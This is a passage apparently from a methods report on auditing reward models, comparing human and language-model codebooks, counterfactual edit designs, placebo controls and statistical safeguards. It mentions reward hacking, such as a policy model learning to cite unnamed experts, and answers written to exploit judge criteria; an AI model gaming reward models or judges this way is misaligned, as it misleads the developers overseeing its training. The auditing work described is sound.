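GPT-4o's own list had much less in common with the human one. It left out 21 of the 49 human codes, including most of those about clinical skills and about how the program differed from a real clinic. Two of the human coders sorted GPT-4o's 137 codes. They matched 43 to a human code, called 36 reasonable alternatives, and rejected 58 as illogical or unsupported by the text.

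The study's design may have made GPT-4o's list look worse than it was. The prompt asked for one to three codes for every passage, however short, which encourages filler, and the two people who judged GPT-4o's codes against another list had helped write that list. The study also covers only one transcript, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

More recently, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that when applying codebooks, capable models agree with people about as well as people agree with one another, even when the codebooks are detailed and were written by other researchers. This doesn't show whether those models would have written the same codebooks.

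### Human lists and model lists

The similarity between human and model lists depends heavily on how strictly researchers compare them. Researchers usually find a close match when they compare broad themes instead of individual codes. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Tools With Human Coding* compared 20 themes that a language model found in news items and tweets about COVID-19 with a human analysis, and rated 13 as full matches and seven as partial ones. *Advancing the science of qualitative patient preference assessment using large language models* reports a median similarity of about 0.8 between the embeddings of human and model themes. That is weak evidence, because even the least similar pair scored 0.71. Two themes about sharing medical data will have similar embeddings even if one is about the benefits and the other about the risks.

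*LOGOS* (Pi, Yang and Nguyen, 2025) compares the codes produced by an automatic coding program with 17 failure types that experts had identified in systems of cooperating AI agents. A language model first merged the program's 286 codes into 30 groups, and a failure type counted as found if any group matched it. The program found 80.4% of the types on average and 88.2% with the best settings. These figures measure how much of the expert list the program recovered, but not how many poor codes it added.

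Comparisons of individual passages and codes show larger differences. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), GPT-4o picked out 56% of the excerpts that people had coded, and a version with an added knowledge base picked out 29%. People and models had chosen different passages, so their lists began to differ before anyone named a code.

Models also tend to group things that people keep separate. *Efficiency vs Depth in AI-Generated and Human-Synthesized Thematic Analyses* used interviews with Ugandan women about obstetric fistula, a childbirth injury. The researchers developed 54 codes and the model developed 39, only four of which the researchers hadn't used. The model grouped different parts of recovery together, while the researchers had separate codes for symptoms after surgery, access to health information and the effects of counselling.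 *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) found the same tendency in themes rather than codes. Its model gave each passage about as many codes as people did, but sorted them into fewer, larger themes.

The human list isn't always better. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), evaluators who didn't know which codes came from people chose the model's codes 58 times out of 95, often because they were concise and specific. *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025) reports higher ratings for models on easy sentences and for people on complex ones. But evaluators who judge codes one passage at a time can't easily see what the whole list leaves out.

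All these studies used interviews, posts and similar texts, not answers scored by a reward model. They also had no outside test to show which of two lists was right, but an auditor has one. If a person lists "condescension" and a model doesn't, the auditor can test it with counterfactual pairs. It therefore makes sense to combine the lists and test every attribute. Keeping only the attributes that every maker found would remove unusual ones, like triple spaces.

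### Eight models and 48 codebooks

In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) used a method they call the Qualitative Variance Audit Framework to test how much a list depends on the model that writes it. They drew on 668 interviews that an AI interviewer had conducted in one organisation, on six themes such as employee engagement and AI training. For each theme, eight models read the same 15 interviews and followed the same instructions to write as few well-separated codes as possible, and no more than 30. This produced 48 codebooks.

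Each model then coded all the interviews, split into 13,166 short passages, three times with its own codebooks and three times with a shared set written by Opus 4.8.

| Model | Codes per codebook | Passages given a code | Alpha between runs, own codebook | Alpha between runs, shared codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 60.6% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.3 | 65.7% | 0.80 | 0.82 |
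| Haiku 4.5 | 17.5 | 67.0% | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Sonnet 5 | 22.0 | 74.5% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Opus 4.8 | 22.2 | 74.1% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Grok 4.5 | 23.5 | 68.1% | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Fable 5 | 24.8 | 70.0% | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek v4-pro | 25.0 | 66.3% | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The longest codebooks had two thirds more codes than the shortest, but they didn't always cover more of the material. DeepSeek had more codes than Opus, but they applied to fewer passages.

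Each model was fairly consistent with itself, with alphas from 0.76 to 0.92 on their own codebooks. When all eight used the shared codebook, alpha between them was only about 0.69. The models therefore differed both in the codes they wrote and in how they applied the same definitions. Reporting only Fable's alpha of 0.92 would not show either difference.

Choosing models from different companies made little difference to the second problem. Agreement was about 0.71 among the four Anthropic models (Opus, Sonnet, Haiku and Fable) and 0.68 among the other four. The Anthropic models used a codebook that one of them had written.

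The models also differed on which codes to grade on an ordered scale. For employee engagement, Haiku proposed grading 15 of its 16 codes this way, while DeepSeek proposed grading none of its 27. Similarly, one model might mark flattery as present or absent while another grades how much there is, and the resulting bias strengths would not be comparable.

Tamme and colleagues had no human codebook to compare with, so they can't say which model's list was best. Each model also wrote only one codebook per theme. If GPT-4.1 had written a second one from the same interviews, it might have differed from the first, so part of the variation between models may be due to chance.

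### What a coarser list hides

For interviews about teamwork, Opus divided workload into five codes: overall sustainability, working hours, its causes, protected time and recovery, and stress or energy. GPT-4.1 used three: intensity and sustainability, how teams prioritised and allocated tasks, and switching between tasks.

An analyst using Opus's list could find that people worked long hours without much stress, or the reverse. GPT-4.1's list would probably put both hours and stress under intensity, so the analyst would have to reread the interviews to separate them. GPT-4.1's list also has a separate code for task switching, which Opus's list would probably include among the causes of workload.

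In an audit, a coarse attribute can hide an effect completely. Suppose an auditor lists "sounds overconfident" where Ana and Ben have two attributes. A quarter of the answers it covers contain an unsupported appeal to authority, which adds 0.6 points of reward. The other three quarters contain only unhedged certainty, which takes away 0.2. The average effect is

0.25 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.2 = 0

so the auditor would report that overconfidence makes no difference. A language model trained against this reward model could still learn to cite unnamed experts.

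A finer list also has drawbacks. If 48 answers have an attribute and the auditor splits it into three equal parts, each estimate comes from 16 answers and its margin of error is about 1.7 times as wide. The auditor also has to correct for more tests. Agreement may fall too. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) reports that coders generally agree well on schemes with few categories, but results vary widely for codebooks with 10 to 30 codes.

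A reasonable compromise is to start with the finer list and combine attributes only after checking that they affect the reward in the same way. An auditor can merge two sets of labels later, but would have to code the answers again to split one.

### Measuring the overlap between lists

Chen and colleagues compare lists without treating any of them as correct. They pool the codes from all the makers, merge those with the same meaning, and measure how much of the pooled list each maker found, giving more weight to codes that several makers found.

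For a simpler example without weights, suppose Ana and Ben's list has 25 attributes, a language model's has 20, and 15 are on both. The pooled list has 30 attributes, of which Ana and Ben's list covers 83% and the model's covers 67%.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many attributes both makers missed. The model found 15 of Ana and Ben's 25 attributes, or 60%. If the 20 attributes on the model's list are also 60% of all attributes, there are about 33 in total. The two lists together contain 30, so about three are on neither. This assumes that the two makers find attributes independently, but both will find obvious ones like bullet points, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

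Someone still has to decide which attributes are the same. Chen and colleagues used language models for this. They tested four models on lists of codes that four people and four versions of a model-based coder had made from 127 online messages. Three models gave similar results, but Gemini 2.5 Pro merged more codes, which raised the measured coverage and overlap by about 4% to 6%. The ranking of the best and worst coders stayed the same.

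They also tested whether a maker could do well just by producing many codes. When they told one coder to produce too many, its coverage rose to 78.7%, so high coverage alone doesn't make a good list. When they gave that coder an unrelated conversation as well, it produced 1,775 codes instead of the usual 514, but its overlap with the other makers fell from 39.6% to 25.2%. An auditor who sees a long list with little overlap should check whether its attributes appear in the answers.

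### Six sources of criteria on the same tests

A list can also be good in one respect and poor in another. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods of writing criteria for language-model judges. Four earlier methods, Inverse Constitutional AI, Auto-Rubric, AutoRule and CritiQ, start from preference pairs. AgentEval starts from a task description. The paper introduces the sixth method, also called PReMISE, which asks a language model how the answers in each pair differ and repeatedly merges similar differences.

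The researchers applied each method to four preference datasets and measured four things:

- structure, meaning how many of five design requirements a criterion meets, such as covering only one behaviour
- reliability, mainly alpha between three judges
- preference fit, including how often a judge given the criteria picks the answer that people preferred
- resistance to exploitation

To measure the last of these, one language model wrote answers meant to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. An answer counted as an exploit if the judge gave it at least 7 out of 10 and a third model confirmed the violation. The table gives averages across the datasets.

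| Source | Criteria | Structure (out of 5) | Alpha | Successful exploits | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0.56 | 52% | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 20.0 | 3.9 | 0.32 | 30% | 68.7% |
| AutoRule | 26.2 | 2.1 | 0.51 | 50% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 5.8 | 4.4 | 0.36 | 44% | 68.1% |
| AgentEval | 4.0 | 3.4 | 0.58 | 33% | 68.2% |
| PReMISE | 20.0 | 4.2 | 0.53 | 46% | 65.0% |

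No source led on every measure. AgentEval had the highest alpha, while Auto-Rubric had the lowest alpha but the highest accuracy. Inverse Constitutional AI came second on alpha but was the easiest to exploit, so judges can agree on a criterion and still all be fooled by the same answer.

The differences in accuracy are too small to justify choosing one list over another. The five earlier methods are within 1.2 points of one another, and in one test a judge with no criteria scored 70.5%, the same as it scored with the best lists. The judge's built-in preferences seem to matter more than the list it is given.

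Alpha depended on the dataset as well as the list. AgentEval's alpha was 0.81 on HH-RLHF but 0.26 on a set of expert questions from Chatbot Arena. Auto-Rubric's average covers only three of the four datasets, but AgentEval's average on those three is still higher (0.54 against 0.32). An auditor should therefore compare lists only on the same answers.

Roy and colleagues' method originally favoured criteria that scored the two answers differently in many pairs, even if people preferred the higher-scoring answer only about half the time. Selecting criteria that tended to score the preferred answer higher raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. In a separate test, they rewrote criteria to close loopholes, which cut successful exploits from 46.4% to 36.0% and lowered alpha only from 0.531 to 0.519.

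These experiments tested judges that were given the criteria before scoring. A reward model is never given the auditor's list, so the figures for accuracy and exploitation don't apply to it. The structural requirements and alpha still apply, because an auditor also needs separate, clearly defined attributes that coders can detect. Two other measures from the study help find attributes that rarely apply or duplicate one another.

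### Rare and redundant attributes

Applicability is the average share of a list's criteria that apply to a prompt. On UltraFeedback, it was 82% for AgentEval's four broad criteria and 3% for Auto-Rubric's 20 narrow ones. A judge using Auto-Rubric's list therefore had, on average, fewer than one applicable criterion per prompt.

For an audit, calculating this separately for each attribute is more informative. An attribute such as "invents details about something that does not exist" will score low on ordinary prompts, which is a reason to write more questions about nonexistent things rather than to delete the attribute.

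Effective dimensionality estimates how many independent things a list measures. The auditor scores many answers on every attribute and calculates the eigenvalues of the scores' covariance matrix, which show how much the scores vary along each independent direction. If sᵢ is each eigenvalue's share of the total,

effective dimensionality = exp( −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ )

Three unrelated attributes that vary equally have shares of 1/3 each, so their effective dimensionality is 3. If two of them always receive the same score, the shares are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the effective dimensionality is about 1.9. On UltraFeedback, it was 15 for PReMISE's 20 criteria and 10 for Auto-Rubric's 20.

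This measure can mislead when some attributes are rare. Suppose a list has two unrelated yes/no attributes, one present in half the answers and the other in 1.6%. The rare attribute varies so little that the effective dimensionality is only about 1.25, although the list has no redundancy. Rescaling the attributes to have the same variance first gives the correct value of 2.

Even a true correlation doesn't show that two attributes are duplicates. Long answers often contain lists, but length and lists can have different effects on the reward. When Roy and colleagues merge criteria, they use a better test and ask whether any answer could score high on one and low on the other. If so, the auditor should keep both attributes and make a counterfactual pair for each.

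Pi and colleagues add a check on new material by building a codebook from one part of a dataset and applying it to the rest without adding codes. They measure reuse, which is the share of codes that appear at least once in the new part. They also have a language model grade how well the codes fit each text and how much of it they cover.

| Method | Reuse | Fit | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open coding by a language model, with no merging | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
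| LOGOS, which merges and refines codes repeatedly | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| LLooM, which keeps only broad codes | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Open coding produced thousands of codes, and most never appeared again. Broader codes appeared again more often but described each text less well. An auditor who aimed only for high reuse would end up with a coarse list that can hide an effect.

Their other measure, stability, compares how often each code appears in the two parts:

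stability = 1 − Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of frequencies

The divergence is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 (with logarithms to base 2) if the two parts share no codes. The measure isn't very sensitive. If a list has two attributes and one accounts for 60% of the marks in the first part but 40% in the second, stability is still 0.97. Looking at the change in each attribute as well is therefore better.

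Reuse and stability show whether one maker's list works on new texts, but not whether another maker would have written the same list. Checking that requires comparing lists from different makers.

### Finding the fault in a definition

The gap between internal and external reliability can be large. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a codebook for politicians' statements about European summits, with categories for claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame and plain description. The original team reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision, but independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43.

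Tai and Li propose a five-step audit that uses a language model to find unclear or missing rules:

1. Have the model code texts that already have human labels, and find the categories where it does worst.
2. See which categories it confuses with one another.
3. Read five to ten of the affected texts and decide whether the fault lies with the model, the codebook or the human labels, or whether the concept itself needs a new rule.
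4. Rewrite only the entries that are unclear or contradictory.
5. Test the old and new versions on labelled texts that played no part in the revision.

They tried this on the summit codebook and on one that sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 types of event. In the second, the model did worst on "other", which the codebook defined mainly as whatever didn't fit elsewhere. The entry for assassination told coders to include bodies found with bullet wounds, but didn't require evidence that the victim had been targeted. Tai and Li gave "other" its own conditions and added that requirement to the assassination entry.

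F1 combines the share of a category's texts that the model finds with the share of its choices for that category that are correct. On new reports, F1 for "other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535.

The summit codebook had contradictory rules for statements about what Europe "should" do. Under one rule they were descriptive, while under another they could count as giving someone credit. After Tai and Li clarified the rules, F1 on new statements rose from 0.589 to 0.653 for sharing credit but fell slightly, from 0.623 to 0.605, for plain description.

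The third step also stopped them from rewriting a codebook entry that wasn't causing the errors. The model often failed to recognise government attacks on civilians, but the human coders had given different labels to nearly identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses. Changing the definition to match those labels would have built the inconsistency into the codebook.

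An auditor could apply the same steps to a list of attributes, using a few hundred hand-labelled answers instead of the news reports. A higher F1 would show that the detector reproduces the human labels better, but it wouldn't show that the new definition is right. Tai and Li suggest that a stronger test would be to have independent people apply both versions of the definition.

Revisions developed with one model did not always help the other. Tai and Li's changes to the violence codebook, developed with Llama, also raised Gemma's F1 for "other" by 0.052. But a change to the summit codebook, developed with Gemma, raised Gemma's F1 for sharing credit by 0.044 and lowered Llama's by 0.029. An auditor who switches detectors should therefore retest the definitions on the hand-labelled answers before comparing the new results with earlier ones.

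## Whether an attribute names what the reward model responds to

Suppose Ana and Ben's list is complete and they agree on every label. An editor adds "Experts agree that" to 100 answers, and the reward rises by 0.4 points on average. The reward model may be responding to the appeal to authority, or to spelling corrections the editor also made, any mention of an expert, or the phrase's firmer tone. The audit would report the same 0.4 in each case, but the developer would have to fix a different problem.

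### Edits with side effects

He and colleagues give an example in which the attribute is asking the user which type of wave they mean. The original answer was a muddled sentence followed by an irrelevant question about water waves on the moon. The editor replaced that question with a clarifying one, and the reward rose by 2.47 points. Removing a similar request from a better answer lowered the reward by only 0.31, so much of the first increase may have come from removing the irrelevant question.

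Stricter instructions reduce such side effects. When *VoirDire* (2026) shortens reviews, it instructs the editor to remove only redundancy and filler and to keep every fact, number, name and claim. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) lets the editor mark an edit as impossible. A second model checks each rewrite against the original, and the program discards rewrites that still fail after one attempt at correction. But if most of the failures involve long or technical answers, the measured effect will mainly describe other kinds of answers.

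Using several editors, as Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy did, exposes the habits of any one of them. It can't expose a habit they share, such as correcting typos. That takes a placebo edit, in which the same editor rewrites the answer but leaves the attribute as it was:

corrected effect = mean change from the attribute edit − mean change from the placebo edit

If placebo edits raise the reward by 0.25 points, only 0.15 of Ana and Ben's 0.4 is left for the appeal to authority.

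A placebo should involve about as much rewriting as the real edit, but an editor told to change nothing may copy the answer. Reber and colleagues avoid this by rewriting the answer twice, so that the second rewrite restores the attribute that the first one changed. Any difference in reward between the result and the original is a side effect of the rewriting, and they found such a difference in real answers rewritten twice for sentiment.

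He et al. also made random edits, but they report only how well those edits introduced or removed the attribute. Scoring the random edits with the reward model would have shown how many pass the two-way test by chance.

A second kind of control should have a known effect. In *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), judges decide whether rewrites preserve the meaning of a passage. Alongside the rewrite under test, they see one that changes only the heading and one that directly contradicts the original. A comparison counts as complete only if judges accept at least 90% of the heading changes and at most 5% of the contradictions. An auditor could include an edit that replaces a right answer with a wrong one. If that edit doesn't change the reward, finding no effect for flattery is only weak evidence that the reward model ignores flattery.

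### Attributes that occur together

Even a clean edit can change two attributes at once. To separate authority from certainty, Ana and Ben need four versions of a sentence.

| | Cites experts | Cites nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | "Experts agree that opened paint keeps for two years." | "Opened paint keeps for two years." |
| Hedged | "Experts say that opened paint may keep for two years." | "Opened paint may keep for two years." |

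Comparing the columns gives the effect of authority at each level of certainty, and comparing the rows gives the effect of certainty with and without experts. Some attributes are hard to separate this way. For example, adding detail always adds words, so the auditor also needs a version without the added detail, padded with filler to the same length.

In *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, Weon and Kang (2026) tested an older public reward model from OpenAssistant by varying comments and correctness independently. They took a correct solution to each of 353 short Python problems, such as cubing the numbers in a list, and made a buggy version by changing one operator or number. They added comments to a copy of each version and ran all 1,412 programs to confirm that the comments hadn't changed which ones passed the problem's tests.

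| | Without comments | With comments |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (x ** 3) | −0.984 | −0.893 |
| Buggy (x ** 4) | −1.131 | −0.955 |

The buggy program with comments scored higher than the correct one without them.

Across all the problems, comments raised the reward by 0.083 on correct code (95% interval 0.011 to 0.157) and by 0.154 on buggy code (0.078 to 0.228). Correct code scored 0.158 points higher than buggy code without comments but only 0.087 higher with them, so comments made the reward model less sensitive to bugs. The model scored correct code without comments above buggy code with comments 50.7% of the time. An audit that added comments only to correct programs would have found the smaller effect and missed the reduced sensitivity to bugs.

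Crossed designs can have side effects too. In Weon and Kang's first attempt, the tool that made the buggy programs also tidied their layout, while the correct programs kept their original layout. Format features could then partly predict which programs were buggy (an AUC of 0.638, where guessing gives 0.5). Passing every program through the same tool fixed this, for the same reason that rewriting twice does.

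### What adjusting for surface form fixed

Weon and Kang next tried to remove the effect of comments from the scores. They fitted a regression that predicted the reward from nine format features, including character count, comment density and whether the code had a docstring (a description inside the program). They then subtracted the predicted reward from each actual reward, using a regression fitted to other problems.

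| Effect on the reward | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Comments, on correct code | +0.083 | −0.041 |
| Comments, on buggy code | +0.154 | +0.035 |
| Correctness, without comments | +0.158 | +0.160 |
| Correctness, with comments | +0.087 | +0.084 |

The intervals for both remaining comment effects include zero but are too wide to show that the effects are gone. The adjusted score was higher for plain correct code than for commented buggy code 58.6% of the time. But correctness still raised the score only about half as much in commented code as in plain code, and subtracting a format score can't fix that.

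A linear adjustment for length alone made things worse, increasing the docstring style's advantage on correct code from 0.083 to 0.620 points. The reward model penalised a single bare comment line by 0.227 points on correct code but rewarded the longer docstring style, so no single adjustment per character could fit both.

The nine-feature correction also failed on new comment styles. The table shows effects on correct code after applying the correction fitted to the first style.

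| Style | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Docstring, inline comments and a closing comment | +0.083 | −0.041 |
| Opening comment, longer docstring and a comment before the result | −0.159 | +0.195 |
| A comment at the end of each line | −1.150 | −0.185 |
| A docstring for the whole file and blank lines | −0.340 | −0.695 |

A deeper problem arises when format and quality occur together in the data. Suppose the reward is

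r = γc + βa + noise

where c is correctness, a is the amount of commenting, both are in standard deviations, and their correlation is ρ. A regression of r on a alone has a slope of β + γρ. Subtracting its prediction leaves

adjusted r = γ(c − ρa) + noise

With γ = 1, β = 0 and ρ = 0.8, the reward model ignores comments, but the correction still subtracts 0.8a. In a simulation with these values and a little noise, the score's AUC for separating good and bad items fell from 0.973 to 0.748. If ρ is 1, the correction removes the correctness signal entirely. In Weon and Kang's main experiment, the correction did not remove the correctness signal because they had made comments equally common in correct and buggy code. Auditors who work from natural answers have no such guarantee, so they should report an adjusted score beside the original instead of replacing it.

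The particular numbers are weak evidence about newer models. A larger reward model from the same family penalised the original comment style, and format explained none of the scores that three recent language-model judges gave to the balanced set of programs.

### Names that are too broad or too narrow

"Comments raise the reward" is too broad a description of these results, because comments lowered the reward for three of the four styles. The attribute "invented quotations" was too narrow, since such quotations turned out to be a special case of false detail.

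An auditor can check whether an attribute's name is too narrow or too broad by testing similar attributes. For example, "Ask a pharmacist" mentions an expert without using one as evidence. If adding that sentence also raises the reward, the name "unsupported appeal to authority" is too narrow. The name is too broad if "studies show" raises the reward but "doctors recommend" doesn't.

The wording of the definition also needs testing, because the editor works from it. Reber and colleagues point out that asking for a "more helpful" answer and asking for one with additional relevant information produce different rewrites, and therefore measure different attributes. The auditor can have someone paraphrase the definition four or five times, make a set of edited answers from each version, and compare the effects. If one paraphrase gives +0.5 and the others give about zero, the effect probably comes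 from something specific to that wording. Auditors of reward models don't seem to have tried this yet. He and colleagues do have a language model grade whether each proposed attribute is too broad for the pair it came from, but this only assesses the wording and doesn't test how the reward responds.

### Designed features and perceived attributes

Auditors often replace a word like "informative" with a feature a program can count. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tests whether such features match what people perceive. It uses PRISM, in which 1,396 participants rated the importance of attributes such as factuality, safety and helpfulness before their conversations. In each conversation, up to four language models answered the participant's opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. Participants later rated their favourite answer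 on the same attributes.

The researchers computed twelve features for 29,347 answers. They designed seven to match the surveyed attributes. For factuality they counted numbers and capitalised words, for safety they counted cautionary phrases, and for helpfulness they measured how similar the answer was to the prompt. The other five, including length and lists, had no counterpart in the survey.

| Perceived attribute | Designed feature | Association |
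|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Few defects, such as repetition or cut-off text | 0.09 |
| Multiple viewpoints | Phrases that introduce viewpoints | 0.08 |
| Factuality | Numbers and capitalised words | 0.01 |
| Helpfulness | Similarity to the prompt | 0.01 |
| Safety | Cautionary phrases | −0.01 |

These associations are in standard deviations, with the other features held constant. Length predicted perceived factuality (0.09) better than the feature designed for it, and had the strongest association with the ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than the alternatives got 5.56 more points, while extra cautionary phrases made almost no difference (0.05).

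An auditor who relied on the cautionary phrases might conclude that people don't reward safety. Whether that is true depends on the measure. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking whether participants who gave an attribute higher priority also rewarded it more, using three measures of each attribute:

- the designed feature
- a mix of all twelve features, weighted to predict what people perceived
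- how other participants had perceived answers from the same language model

The match between priorities and ratings averaged 0.00 for the designed features, 0.33 for the mix and 0.85 for other people's perceptions. A value of 0.85 means that participants who ranked an attribute one standard deviation higher gave 0.85 more points for each standard deviation increase in that attribute. The averages for the designed features and other people's perceptions still differed significantly after correction (p = 0.002), but the average for the mix did not differ clearly from either (p = 0.13 for both).

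General quality doesn't fully explain the result. When the researchers analysed other people's perceptions alone, the average was 0.93. It fell to −0.06 when they paired each priority with perceptions of a different attribute. But perceptions averaged over many people are also more reliable than a feature of one answer, which could account for part of the gap between them. The result needs repeating on other data because the researchers planned the analysis of other people's perceptions only as a secondary check and added the mix and the three-way comparison later.

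To check an attribute's name, auditors can have people rate some answers for "informative" or "cautious" without seeing the detector's rule. A learned feature's fidelity score shows whether its description fits the feature's values, but not whether readers would use the same word. For some attributes, such as factuality, agreement with readers isn't enough. People perceived longer answers as more factual, but nobody in this study checked whether they were.

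### Whether the people who build the list may see the scores

The main argument for showing the scores is that it saves time. An answer has hundreds of describable features, and the scores help identify the ones worth describing. Movva and colleagues' autoencoder learned its features without preference labels, and on average about ten of the 25 named features per dataset did not predict people's choices. Each of those features still takes effort to name and test. Scores can also draw attention to features that a reader would otherwise dismiss as accidental, such as odd spacing.

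The argument against showing auditors the scores is that they can then find a feature that seems to explain the scores but fits only by chance. Suppose an auditor reads five high-scoring and five low-scoring answers and looks for a feature that all the high ones have and all the low ones lack. A feature that occurs at random in half of all answers has a 1/2¹⁰ chance of fitting this pattern, or about one in a thousand. An auditor who considers a thousand such features should expect about one to fit perfectly by chance. Knowing the scores can also affect how the auditor names a feature, since the same sentence may seem "authoritative" in a high-scoring answer and "overconfident" in a low-scoring one.

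Attributes such as "high quality" and "impressive" would predict the reward very well without explaining it, because they nearly repeat the outcome. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (Pandey and Jajoo, 2026) avoids this problem in a study of consumers. The researchers asked 94 people in India to rate their interest in buying each of three sunscreens and explain why. They listed the reasons for and against without using the ratings as labels, then merged them into families such as price, trust in the evidence and fit with a daily routine. They set aside codes that nearly repeat the outcome, such as an explicit intention to buy.

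The language models that applied the codebook received each explanation and the product description, but no ratings, rankings or final choices. They could mark a reason only if the respondent had given it, whether or not the advertisement stressed it. Adding the seven main reasons to a model that already included the respondents' backgrounds and the products cut its average error on new respondents from 0.863 to 0.625 points on a five-point scale.

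This blinding was incomplete. Respondents wrote their explanations after giving their ratings, and someone who writes "I would never pay that" has more or less revealed the rating. The codebook also drew on everyone's explanations, including those of the respondents later held out for testing. The first problem doesn't arise in an audit of ordinary answers written before the reward model scored them. The second is easily avoided by using different texts to build the list and to test it.

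That separation settles most of the argument about whether people should see the reward scores. People who propose attributes can see the scores of the answers they read, because a proposal that fits only noise will fail when it is tested on new answers. Coders who apply the finished definitions should never see the scores. If a coder marks doubtful cases as "flattering" whenever the reward is high, the coding errors will correlate with the reward, and testing on new answers won't remove that correlation.

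### Separate samples and many tests

*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) recommends splitting the texts at random, building the codebook on one part and estimating effects only on the other. Researchers can then try several codebooks on the first part without picking one that happens to give significant results.

Suppose 100 attributes have no effect, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1 points. The largest estimate will be about +0.25 on average. Measuring that attribute again on new answers removes this bias, because the new estimate will average zero. However, testing on half the data makes the margin of error about 1.4 times as wide. Interviewers may have to accept the wider margin, but an auditor can usually generate more answers.

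All the answers to one question should stay on the same side of a train/test split. When Weon and Kang let the correct and buggy versions of a problem fall on opposite sides, a predictor that saw only format got an AUC of 0.398. The value should have been 0.5, because format carried no information about correctness, but the predictor had learned from one version of a problem and then guessed wrongly about the other.

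Using separate samples also reduces the correction needed for multiple tests. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy tried about 6,400 attributes but had to correct for only the 17 that reached the last set of questions. Chen and colleagues used Holm's method, which, like Bonferroni's, limits the chance of even one false finding but misses fewer real ones. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. With p-values of 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.040, the limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so all four pass. Bonferroni's limit is 0.0125 for all four, so only the first passes.

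Neither method helps if the auditor looks at the test results, rewrites a definition and tests it again on the same answers. Those answers have become part of the discovery sample, so the new definition needs to be tested on fresh ones.

### When a preference is a fault

These tests can establish only that a reward model prefers something. Weon and Kang say only that comments are irrelevant to whether a program passes its tests, and they leave open whether comments are good. Someone learning Python might want comments in every answer. Calling the preference a fault requires a standard, which several people could supply.

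Researchers often decide for themselves which attributes count as surface attributes. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) calls a judge biased if it systematically gives different scores to two answers that differ only in surface attributes. This definition works for edits such as adding triple spaces, but the paper also treats inserting a plausible academic citation as a surface edit. A careful reader might well want to mark an answer down for a citation that doesn't exist.

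Whether a preference is a fault is less open to dispute when the test questions have known answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests five reward models mainly on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, so it can relate each bias to accuracy. Almost anyone would agree that preferring wrong answers to right ones is a fault. This method can't settle questions of tone or layout, which have no right answer to check.

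For some attributes, auditors usually compare the reward model's choices with people's. *BiasReducer* includes a benchmark of 1,000 pairs in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, but a person preferred the shorter one. The benchmark tests whether a reward model also prefers the shorter answer in these pairs. However, a reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%, so a high score doesn't show that its preferences match people's. The auditor also needs pairs in which people preferred the longer answer.

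Majorities can be poor judges of some attributes. People in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study chose the more sycophantic answer about half the time, but a developer may still decide that its assistant shouldn't flatter anyone. A published policy is a reasonable standard in that case, provided the audit names it. A paper by He and colleagues lists precise statements of uncertainty as a form of reward hacking, and in its example the answer adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" to a forecast. The objection is fair there because the user had supplied nothing that would justify that range. But precise probabilities are useful when they are well tested, as a weather forecaster's 80% can be, and a developer who trained an assistant never to give them would lose that benefit.

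People also differ in how much they favor longer answers. In Chen and colleagues' study, an answer one standard deviation longer raised ratings by 0.23 standard deviations on average, but this effect varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the effect is normally distributed, about 9% of people rate longer answers lower. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight.

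An audit should therefore report the change in reward, the standard and the human votes separately, as in this invented example.

| Attribute | Change in reward | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | +0.6 | Developer's policy | Fault |
| Triple spaces | +0.4 | Votes of 60 readers | 58 prefer the answer without them |
| Comments in code | +0.1 | Votes of 60 programmers | 31 prefer comments, 29 do not |

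A majority of 31 isn't enough reason to change the last row to "no bias". The split might mean that nobody cares much, or that beginners want comments and experts find them irritating. Those possibilities call for different responses, because in the second case the reward model could learn to take account of who is asking.

To tell whether programmers fall into groups with different preferences, the auditor needs repeated votes from the same people. If each programmer judges 20 pairs, and about half choose the code with comments nearly every time while the rest almost never do, there are two groups. A few votes per person would not be enough to show this. Chen and colleagues had a median of six conversations per person, and when they estimated each person's preferences separately from each half of those conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02.
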